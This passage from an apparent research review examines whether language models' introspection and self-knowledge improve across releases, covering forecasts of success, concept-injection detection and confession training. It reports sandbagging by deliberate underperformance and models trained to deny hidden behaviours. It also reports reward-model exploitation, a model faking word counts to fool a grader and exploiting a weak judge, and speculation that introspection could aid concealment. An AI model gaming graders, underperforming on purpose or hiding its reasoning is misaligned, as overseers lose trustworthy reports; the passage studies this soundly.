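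Part of the fall in Claude's overconfidence may come from a higher success rate rather than better forecasts. If a model always forecasts 90% and its success rate rises from 40% to 60%, its overconfidence falls from 50 points to 30. Barkan and colleagues ordered the models within each family by a capability score that includes results on these same programming problems, so higher-ranked models tend to solve more of them. The rising AUROC is better evidence that the forecasts improved, since a model that always forecasts 90% would stay at 0.5. The capability order may not match the order of release.

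In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could see the results of its earlier contracts. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgment would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more selective, accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even.

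Sonnet didn't get better over the nine contracts at telling which tasks it would complete. It could already do this better than chance, and it profited from that ability by turning down more tasks. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, even after seeing itself fail on half of its tasks.

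The models' decisions were consistent with their forecasts, but each model had to write its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so the decision could follow from the number it had just written. The consistency therefore seems to be weaker evidence that models report their confidence reliably than Barkan and colleagues take it to be.

The contract experiment also provides little evidence of self-knowledge in the stricter sense. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed, so a model could do perfectly by knowing what is hard for language models in general. The first experiment doesn't have this limitation, but it too lacks a cross-model control, though the data would allow one because all the models attempted the same problems.

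### Losing track during longer tasks

A model working as an agent takes many steps with software tools and gets more information as it goes, so it might forecast its success better after reading the code and running some tests. Barkan and colleagues checked this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a software project. They allowed 70 tool calls per task and asked for a new forecast after each one. They tested five OpenAI entries and five Claude entries, some with reasoning switched on.

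All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly became confident about tasks they would solve. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and the AUROC ended up below its starting value. Several regained some ability to distinguish successes from failures when asked to reflect on their finished work.

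Most of the OpenAI models improved their discrimination step by step. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. On both measures, the reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse. Only four of the ten entries discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step.

Overconfidence makes one kind of deception harder. A model that wanted to hide its abilities by scoring exactly 50% on a test would have to know which questions it could solve, so that it could deliberately miss the right number of them. An overconfident model would fail some questions it expected to solve and score well below its target, which evaluators might notice. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly in later models.

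People aren't very good at predicting their own performance either. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Trent Cash and colleagues in which models predicted how they would do on trivia and on interpreting drawings about as well as people did, or better. There is no human comparison for the longer programming tasks, and one would be expensive to set up.

### Declining to answer in 2026

Developers now publish their own measurements of how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, appeared in September 2026. It reports results on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer without searching the web. The score is

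$$\text{net score} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{questions}}$$

and a question the model declines counts as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. That is slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. It declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

A right answer adds as much to the score as a wrong one takes away, so if the two models otherwise know the same things, a nearly unchanged score means that the extra answers were right about half the time, or slightly less. At that accuracy, answering scores about the same as declining. The newer model seems more willing to guess, and the result is no evidence that it is better at telling what it knows.

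The net score is a poor measure of self-knowledge because it also rewards knowing more. A model that answered every question and got 80% right would score 0.60, higher than Mythos 5.1, without ever recognising that it didn't know an answer. The two Mythos models may therefore have outscored earlier Claude models because they know more, because they judge better when to decline, or both.

The model that answers the most questions correctly isn't necessarily the best at recognising what it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, an independent ranking, but only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing or admitting ignorance.

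A model can also give a wrong answer without misjudging its knowledge. Anthropic measured how often models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, and Mythos 5.1 did so more often than other recent Claude models. When its instructions called for it, the model would write that the moon landing was faked, after reasoning that the claim was false but would do little harm. In the same card's simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. Neither this result nor Opus 4.8's more honest accounts of its coding work is evidence that the models predict their own success any better.

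## Training models to report on their own workings

A developer can improve a model's self-reports without making the model more capable. Plunkett and colleagues, for instance, made GPT-4o's self-reports more accurate by fine-tuning it on correct ones. If a company did this between two releases, the newer model would look more self-aware even if nothing else about it had changed. The model may have gained a real skill, become more willing to state information it already had, or learned to recognise only the kind of case used in training.

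### Describing features and decisions

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to describe its own internals, and whether it does this better than another model trained on the same descriptions. They got the correct answers from interpretability methods, which measure what happens inside a model.

The main task was to describe features, here meaning directions in the activations. A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". To check a description $E$, the researchers gave it to a separate model, the simulator, which estimated how strongly a feature of that description would respond to each token of a text. They then correlated the estimates with the real responses:

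$$\text{simulator score}(E) = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(h_t \cdot v,\ \hat a_t(E)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ denotes the target model's activations on token $t$, $v$ is the feature's direction, and $\hat a_t(E)$ is the simulator's estimate.

The researchers inserted the direction into the explaining model's input as if it were a word, and trained the model to reply with the description. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to explain its own features and several other models to explain those same features, then tested them all on features they had not seen. A judge model compared the new descriptions with existing reference descriptions. In a harder test, the models described whole activation patterns from ordinary text, and the simulator scored their descriptions. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 100.

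| Model explaining Llama 3.1 8B | New features (judge) | Whole activations (simulator) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion learned from scratch | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B or a much larger Llama explained it. But the closely related Llama 3 8B explained it equally well, so the advantage extends to similar models. Li and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the two models' activations. Song and colleagues raised similarity between models as an objection to self-prediction.

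Some of the outside models' disadvantage comes from differences in activation format. The 70B model's activations are lists of a different length, so the researchers had to convert each direction into a form that model could use. Fitting this conversion beforehand to align the two models' activations nearly tripled the 70B model's score on whole activations. Llama 3.1 8B needs no conversion because the directions are already in its own format. This is a real advantage, and it reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its own.

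The model also doesn't have to notice a state, because the researchers give it a direction and ask what it means. The model that answers is a fine-tuned copy of the one it describes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. They froze the original because they wanted to explain a finished model.

The other two tasks test whether an explainer model can predict what causes Qwen3-8B's answers. In one, the researchers give Qwen a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replace part of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what. The trained Qwen predicted the exact outcome 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. In the other, they add a hint such as "Hint: B" to an exam question, and the explainer predicts how Qwen's answer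 would change without the hint. Trained Qwen scored 83.4%, trained Llama 58.1% and untrained Qwen 8.9%.

The 25-point lead on hints is surprising, because *Would this change your answer?* found no such lead for Qwen3-8B on questions about changed prompts. Li and colleagues' version may be easier to simulate internally, since there is only one kind of change and the answer is a single letter. Part of the gain over untrained Qwen came from correcting its tendency to underreport the effect of hints. Untrained Qwen said in only 8.6% of cases that the hint had changed its answer, although it had in about half.

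### An adapter that gets models to describe their habits

*Introspection Adapters* applies the same idea to behaviours acquired in training. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic. They then trained a single adapter so that any variant with the adapter attached would describe its own habit.

Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they had been trained to deny. An AI investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool. The investigator had ten guesses per model, so both figures overstate its accuracy. The adapter's lead over methods that study the model from outside is modest.

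Larger models described their habits more often than smaller ones only after training with an adapter. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion weights all did so less than 10% of the time. With one, the rate rose with size, from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for the largest.

The reports also have gaps. One test model had learned 52 related habits that exploited flaws in its reward model, the program that scored its answers in training. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never said that its overall aim was to get high scores. The adapter's reports mentioned underperforming 33.0% of the time for two models that deliberately underperformed, and 15.8% of the time for models that did not.

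A developer checking a new release would also want to know about behaviours that were there from the start. In two cases, the adapter reported the behaviour 8% and 10% of the time when the behaviour was already in the model on which the researchers trained the adapter, compared with 22% and 26% when they added it afterwards.

### Learning to notice an injection

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to notice and name injected concepts. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. In half of the training examples, the model had to identify an injected concept. In the rest, the prompt suggested the wrong concept, the injected vector was random noise, or nothing was injected.

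| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Names the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The trained models named concepts correctly far more often than the much larger Qwen3-235B, which was right at most 13.9% of the time when Lederman and Mahowald tested it without such training. The trained models could also name concepts they had never seen in training, so they had not just memorised the 500.

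None of the models raised a false alarm in 125 clean trials. But when the researchers varied which token received the injection, Gemma's false-positive rate was 4% to 6%, including 5% at the position used in the main test.

The trained skill is also narrow in which vectors it detects. Rivera and Africa used other standard methods to make new vectors for the same kind of concept, all of the same size. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the new vectors when they pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, and 9% or fewer when they pointed elsewhere. It also reported "no injection" for 94% of random vectors, as it had been trained to do, although this was false because its activations had been altered. The model had learned to recognise vectors made by roughly one recipe, so Rivera and Africa describe it as a geometric detector rather than a general detector of anomalies.

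The training also made the models worse at other tasks. Gemma's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the added weights by a tenth kept detection at 100% in that test but recovered only part of the loss. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

Noticing an injection also did not help a model resist it. When the researchers injected vectors that pushed five models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the difference arises because strong injections made the originals too incoherent to give a usable answer. Even without an injection, training raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen 2.5 32B obeyed from 1% to 23%. That fits the finding in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*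 that removing the refusal direction made models better at detecting injections. But fine-tuning for other purposes can also weaken refusals, so the link to introspection is uncertain.

### A small model overtakes larger ones

Asking a small model whether it detects an injected concept can be uninformative. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and found that this made it more inclined to say yes by almost exactly the same amount whether they asked about injected thoughts or whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, a question that a bias towards "yes" can't help it answer.

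They then fine-tuned three Llama models on this task. The averages below cover many combinations of layer and strength, and guessing would score 10%.

| Model size | Average before | Average after | Best setting before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| 3 billion weights | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% |
| 8 billion weights | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% |

The two larger models could already do the task perfectly at the right setting, so training widened the range of settings at which they succeeded. The smallest model learned to do something it could not do before and ended up with the highest average. Comparing these models after training would therefore suggest that introspection declines with size.

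Hahami and colleagues also say that the skill transferred to a task the models had not trained on, picking the sentence with the stronger of two injections. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but chance is 50%. At its best setting it rose from 49.9% to 100%, so some transfer occurred, but the model fails at most settings, which makes it hard to call this a general ability.

### What a prompt can do without any training

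Models can get much better at detecting injected concepts without any change to their weights. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, a 2025 blog post by Vogel on vgel.me, studies Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel injected a concept while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, removed the injection, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The model always seemed to say no, so Vogel measured the probability it gave to "yes" as its next word.

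| Prompt | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" after injecting "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.15% | 0.52% |
| With an explanation of how models could introspect | 0.76% | 53.1% |
| The same, but wrong about where the injection was | 3.3% | 22.3% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 0.02% | 4.2% |

The explanation, which also included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions with obvious answers, even under injection. Results varied by concept, and "bread" reached only 20.2% with the full explanation.

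*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, complicates the idea that accurate information about introspection enables a model to introspect. It tested 24 prompts with nine concepts on the same model. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, ranged from 50.1%, about chance, to 84.0%. The best prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and added meaningless filler. Falsely telling the model that someone had fine-tuned its weights worked about as well as correctly describing the injection, which supports Singh and colleagues' view that models can't tell what kind of interference has occurred.

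The explanation that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% with no added text to 37.9%. A score below 50% means the model said yes more often without an injection than with one. So a single change to the prompt can reverse the ranking of two models.

Qwen's internal layers also contain information that its answers leave out. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated Qwen's intermediate layers into words, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. The model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, though it never chose "cats" or "bread" correctly.

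Their control questions leave some doubt. Injection barely affected questions with clear answers, but it shifted answers to questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift on the introspection question. This is consistent with injections pushing uncertain answers towards "yes", a possibility that Lindsey's control questions could not exclude.

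### Owning up afterwards

Another way to improve a model's self-reports is to train it to admit misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a violation does not lower the model's reward.

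In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, which could fool a careless grader, but the counts were wrong. In its confession, the model wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words, which anyone could have found by counting.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, it depends on how often the model misbehaved. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 20% of responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

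Most of the failures happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Better self-knowledge would have helped in those cases, but training for honesty can't supply it. In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with rewards from a weak judge that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the judge, its main answers became less accurate, but its confessions became more accurate because admitting the exploit was the easiest way to get the confession reward. This is good evidence about incentives, and it would hold even if the model had no access to its internal states.

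Confessions could involve introspection when the transcript doesn't show whether the model misbehaved. For example, a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake, and only the model's internal states would distinguish them. To show that confessions draw on those states, researchers would have to compare the confessions with another model's judgments of the same transcript.

### Skill, willingness or a narrow detector

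Singh and colleagues leave fine-tuned models out of their tests because fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. The evidence from inside trained models is mixed. In Gemma 2 9B, Rivera and Africa found that the later layers gradually turn different injected vectors towards one shared direction, from which the model produces its report. The original model already transformed the vectors in a similarly predictable way, but its version of the transformation did not trigger a report in the trained model. They suggest that training redirected an existing computation towards a new output, which would be something between uncovering an ability and adding one.

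It is more informative to test whether the ability transfers to different tasks. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each of their three tasks, so their results don't show that learning to describe features helps a model predict the effect of a hint. Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training barely improved other kinds of self-knowledge. *Introspection Adapters* has the broadest transfer so far, since its adapter described behaviours quite unlike those in its training, but it covers only one kind of report. Until training on one kind of report improves other kinds, the safest interpretation is that the model has become better at the kind of question it was trained on. For example, a model trained on published injection tests could become nearly perfect at them, yet it might still miss almost every vector made by a different method.

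## Whether the gains form a trend

When Anthropic published the concept-injection results, it noted that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had done best. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls it likely that models' introspective capabilities will keep growing more sophisticated. That prediction depends on four claims, any one of which could be false even if the others are true: newer models score higher, greater capability is the reason, the gain is in self-knowledge, and the gain will continue.

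### Tests that include models from 2026

Few experiments reach the models of 2026. Blandfort and Pawar tested several, but they compared large models with small ones, not new with old.

*AgentTime* (2026) has coding agents estimate their own scores on ProgramBench, a benchmark that grades programs with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by 20 percentage points on average, and their estimates had little correlation with their actual scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s for a run that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points. On php-src, the PHP source code, both Sol and Opus 5 recognised that the run had gone badly, but they guessed about 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

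Opus 5's caution doesn't establish progress over Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave its estimates in the same turn as the work, while the results for Opus 5 come from a separate turn, and a model may judge its work more harshly when it looks back in a later turn. A general shift towards caution also doesn't show that Opus 5 is better at telling good runs from bad ones.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026), a benchmark of self-awareness in AI agents, includes four successive OpenAI models. Each model gets one score for knowing, one for acting, and a combined score. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the first two, so it falls closer to the lower one. The table gives the combined scores for one group of tasks.

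| Model | Single-hop tasks | Parallel tasks | Multi-hop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 59.2 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 68.7 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 83.1 | 46.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 73.0 | 29.8 | 25.5 |

Scores mostly rise up to GPT-5 and then fall on all three kinds of task. On multi-hop tasks, the score for knowing is 83.9% for GPT-5 and 37.7% for GPT-5.5. A newer model seems unlikely to have lost so much self-knowledge, so the fall probably comes from a change in post-training or in how the model handles this kind of task. The jump at GPT-5 may come from reasoning rather than from a newer generation, because the benchmark classes GPT-5 as a reasoning model and GPT-4.1 as an ordinary one. The small reasoning model o4-mini scored 83.5 on single-hop tasks, about the same as GPT-5.

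### The cases side by side

The next table compares the main cases. A test of presence shows that a model can do something under favourable conditions, or slightly better than chance, while a test of reliability measures how accurate the model's reports are across many cases.

| Ability | Study | Models | Do scores rise? | Does the rise survive a comparison with other models? | What the test measures |
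|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting its next answer | Binder and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, 2022–2024 | The lead over an outsider grows from 0.8 points to about 13, then stays level | Yes, but the outsiders differ | Presence |
| Forecasting rates of behaviour | Blandfort and Pawar | Twelve entries, late 2024 to 2026 | No clear rise with scale | No rise to test | Reliability |
| Explaining its answers | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | 18 models, mostly 2025 | Only among small models | Untested; 5–12% of the benefit is specific to the model | Reliability |
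| Describing trained preferences | Atkinson and colleagues | Five sizes of Qwen3, 2025 | Only at the largest size | Untested | Reliability |
| Noticing an injected concept | Lindsey | Nine Claude models, 2024–2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 lead, with no clear order among the rest | Untested | Presence |
| Locating a disturbance | Rubin and colleagues | Checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B | Yes, during pretraining | Untested | Presence |
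| Passing on questions it would get wrong | *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* | 17 models and variants, 2024–2025 | Yes, on three of four question sets | Partly tested, with controls for difficulty | Presence |
| Forecasting success at coding | Barkan and colleagues | Llama, GPT and Claude families, to 2025 | Only for Claude | Untested | Reliability |
| Scoring its finished work | *AgentTime* | Four models, 2026 | Unclear | Untested | Reliability |
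| Knowing and acting as an agent | *From Knowing to Acting* | GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, 2024–2026 | Up to GPT-5, then down | Untested | Reliability |

The clearest gains come from tests of whether a model has an ability at all. In tests of how reliable the ability is, the gains are limited to one model family or a range of model sizes, or they reverse. The column on other models is also mostly empty, so for most of these abilities nobody knows whether any gain is specific to the model.

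### Newer models score higher

The best support for a trend is Lindsey's series, in which the two most capable of nine models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, did best at introspection. If introspection were unrelated to capability, this would happen by chance one time in 36. But the two models are close relatives, and counting them as one raises the chance to one in eight. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* covers models from six developers and finds increasingly strong signs of metacognition in frontier models introduced since early 2024.

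The main objection is that researchers have rarely given successive releases the same test. Joining up results for Google's Gemma models from different studies, for example, would be misleading. Gemma 2 9B detected none of the injections in Rivera and Africa's test before they trained it. Gemma 3 27B detected about 39% in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. The largest Gemma 4 model scored about 95% when Hahami and colleagues asked which of two injections was stronger. These scores rise steeply over three generations, but the models differ in size, the researchers used different vectors and strengths, and a model that guessed on the last test would score 50%.

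The two longest-running signs of improvement, in injection tests and in forecasting success at coding, both come from Claude models, so they may reflect something particular to how Anthropic trains its models. The evidence conflicts even among Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that helped its team by passing on questions, and Opus 4.1, released ten months later, did not.

Outsiders can't inject concepts into Claude models, which is why Singh and colleagues tested open ones. There seems to be no published run of Lindsey's full test on a later Claude model. Anyone can repeat the behavioural tests on closed models, but only while those models stay the same. Blandfort and Pawar warn that commercial models change over time, and they released their measurements so that others could at least check the analysis.

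### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose Anthropic ran the injection test on a successor to Opus 4.1. In one version of the prompt, Opus 4.1 succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, which is 9 trials. A standard 95% interval for its true success rate, with $\hat p = 0.18$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 0.203 \pm 0.105$$

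or about 10% to 31%. If the successor scored 15 out of 50, or 30%, the usual test for a difference between two rates would give

$$z = \frac{0.30 - 0.18}{\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76 \times \left(\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}\right)}} \approx 1.4$$

where 0.24 is the success rate of the two models combined. Researchers usually require a value of at least 1.96. Two equally good models would differ by this much or more about one time in six, so a headline such as "introspection up by two-thirds" would be unjustified. The successor would need 18 successes, twice as many as Opus 4.1, to pass. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 18% to 30%, researchers would need about 200 trials per model. They could manage with fewer by testing both models on the same concepts and comparing them concept by concept, provided that the models find the same concepts hard.

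Reporting each model's best setting adds a bias that grows with the number of models and settings. If a model truly succeeds on 10% of trials at each of 20 combinations of layer and strength, and the results at different settings are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one setting will show 9 or more successes in 50 trials, an apparent rate of 18% or higher. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of concepts and scoring the model on another. The bias is less of a worry for Opus 4.1, because two versions of the prompt gave similar rates.

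### Greater capability is the reason

Size is a reasonable stand-in for capability among models from the same developer and generation. Hahami and colleagues tested three Llama and three Gemma 4 models with 1,000 injected vectors each, and concluded that introspective ability generally increases with size, though not at every step. In the Gemma 4 family, accuracy at picking the stronger injection rose with size, from about 85% to 90% to 95%. But size is hard to define even within this family, because the largest Gemma has 26 billion weights and uses only about 4 billion at a time, roughly as many as the middle model has.

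Rubin and colleagues tested OLMo 3 32B at different points in its training by asking it which of nine sentences they had disturbed. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, it performed at chance (11.1%). The released base model was right 89.6% of the time. The ability therefore developed without any post-training, which is good evidence that it doesn't come only from how developers teach assistants to talk.

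But the researchers also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. It was right 98.3% of the time at the early checkpoint, when the model was still guessing, and 37.2% of the time before any training, when the weights were random. So the information was available almost from the start, and during pretraining the model learned to use it in an answer. Rubin and colleagues also chose the layer and strength at which the released model scored best, which tends to favour the last point in the series.

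Post-training is the most serious rival explanation, because it can change a score greatly without changing capability. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate by 53 points, while the best Claude models in Lindsey's injection test scored only about 20%. *Introspection Adapters* attributes its larger models' better results to the adapter working better in them, not to larger models being more inclined to report. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* found marked differences between models of similar capability and suggests that post-training plays a role.

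Capability probably limits what a model can report about itself, while post-training and the prompt determine how much of that a test reveals. To separate these effects, researchers could give several pretrained models the same post-training, test each with the same set of prompts, and report the full range of scores. If a newer model scored higher on its worst prompt than an older model did on its best, the gain would be hard to explain by greater willingness to report alone.

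### The gain is knowledge of the self

A rising score is evidence of better self-knowledge only if the model's lead over an outsider also rises. For generation $g$, that lead is

$$A_g = \text{accuracy of the model about itself} - \text{accuracy of an outsider about the model}$$

Suppose an older model predicts its own behaviour correctly 40% of the time and an outsider manages 35%. If the newer model scores 60% and its outsider 57%, accuracy has risen by 20 points, but the lead has shrunk from 5 points to 3. This comparison is fair only if the outsider improves along with the model. If researchers kept the same old outsider, newer models would outscore it simply because they are better at forecasting in general.

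Binder and colleagues' experiment is the only one in the table where the lead itself seems to grow, and the growth looks more like a threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than a steady increase.

Blandfort and Pawar raise the best objection. They suggest that every model learns a similar general description of how AI assistants behave from pretraining text. If that description becomes more accurate from one generation to the next, a newer model's self-reports will too, even if it has learned nothing about itself.

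A model may not need introspection to know what it knows. Lindsey describes earlier work on a model in which the mechanism for recognising a person or thing seems to operate separately from the one for retrieving facts about them. Such a model could become better at declining questions because its recognition mechanism improved, without inspecting its own activations. That improvement would still be useful, but it would not support a forecast about introspection in general.

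This claim has the least evidence of the four. Binder and colleagues measured $A_g$ for three OpenAI models, the latest being GPT-4o, and nobody else appears to have measured it over several releases from one developer.

### The gain will continue

Lindsey's paper is more cautious than Anthropic's summary of it, and says the capacity "may continue to develop". Barkan and colleagues say calibration could improve quickly, but they raise this as a risk to prepare for. None of these forecasts gives a rate or a date, so it is hard to see what later result would contradict them.

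Scores on the injection test have clearly improved only once, between the other Claude models and the Opus 4 line. Predicting further gains requires a reason to expect the ability to keep growing. It may develop with general intelligence, as other unplanned abilities have. Blandfort and Pawar give a reason for doubt, at least about forecasts of behaviour, because nothing in pretraining or preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The results on locating a disturbance suggest that pretraining can produce some sensitivity to internal states as a by-product, but this doesn't extend to a model knowing how it would behave across hundreds of conversations.

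Developers could also produce gains by training models on correct self-reports, or by letting a model look up a record of its past behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar think could produce accurate first-person statements without introspection. Such gains would depend on what a company chose to train, and could appear suddenly in one release and disappear in the next. GPT-5.5's fall on *From Knowing to Acting* suggests that this can happen to a benchmark score.

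### What accuracy each use would need

Anthropic hopes developers will one day be able to ask a model to explain its thought processes, and use the answers to check its reasoning and fix unwanted behaviour. The accuracy they need depends on how they use the answers.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an unusual internal state, and a developer can investigate ten alarms to find each real one. A model that notices 20% of these states would need a false-positive rate below about 0.18%. To be 95% confident of that, the developer would have to run about 1,700 control trials with no false alarms, and Lindsey ran 100 per model. The standard can be lower when false alarms do little harm. Anthropic suggests that even unreliable introspection could help a model recognise that someone has jailbroken it, and a false alarm there might only make the model more careful for one conversation.

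Using a model's self-reports to rule out a hidden tendency is much harder. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has such a tendency, and the model reports nothing. If models report hidden tendencies 20% of the time and never raise false alarms, the chance falls only to about 8%. To bring it down to 1%, models would have to report them about 91% of the time. For planted behaviours, even the investigator using an introspection adapter succeeded only 59% of the time, with ten guesses per model.

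A developer with limited time might test only the tenth of situations that a model's forecasts rank as riskiest. If forecasts and behaviour follow a roughly normal distribution, the average risk of those situations will exceed the overall average by about 1.75 standard deviations times the correlation between forecasts and behaviour. With Blandfort and Pawar's figures, that is 0.07 standard deviations for plain self-reports (correlation 0.04), 0.42 for forecasts from the exact questions (0.24) and 0.93 for the average behaviour of other models (0.53). If a developer has already measured similar models, asking the new one is worthwhile only if its answers add information that those measurements lack. Self-reports would be most valuable for behaviour that differs from model to model. For breaking airline policy, however, neither the other models' average (-0.09) nor plain self-reports (0.01)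 were useful.

If a failure does nine times as much harm as a success does good, an agent should attempt only tasks with at least a 90% chance of success. If it estimates 90% when the true chance is 70%, each attempt will on average do net harm equal to twice the benefit of a success. Overestimates of 20 points, like those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in *AgentTime*, are harmful in high-stakes work, while an agent that underestimates itself mostly turns down some tasks it could have done.

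All these calculations assume that the model reports what it knows. Lindsey notes, as a speculation, that introspective awareness might also help a model deceive people or scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims. Anthropic adds that a model that understands its own thinking might learn to misrepresent or conceal it selectively. The rate of accurate reports is the product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{accurate report}) = P(\text{knows}) \times P(\text{tells} \mid \text{knows})$$

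If models' self-knowledge rose from 20% to 80% over several generations while their candor fell from 100% to 25%, the score, which is the product of the two, would stay at 20%. A developer would see no trend, although the models had become much better at knowing themselves and much less candid. Tests with cooperative models can't distinguish this case from one in which neither changed. Researchers would need tests in which the model has a reason to hide something, along with a measurement of its activations that doesn't depend on what it reports.
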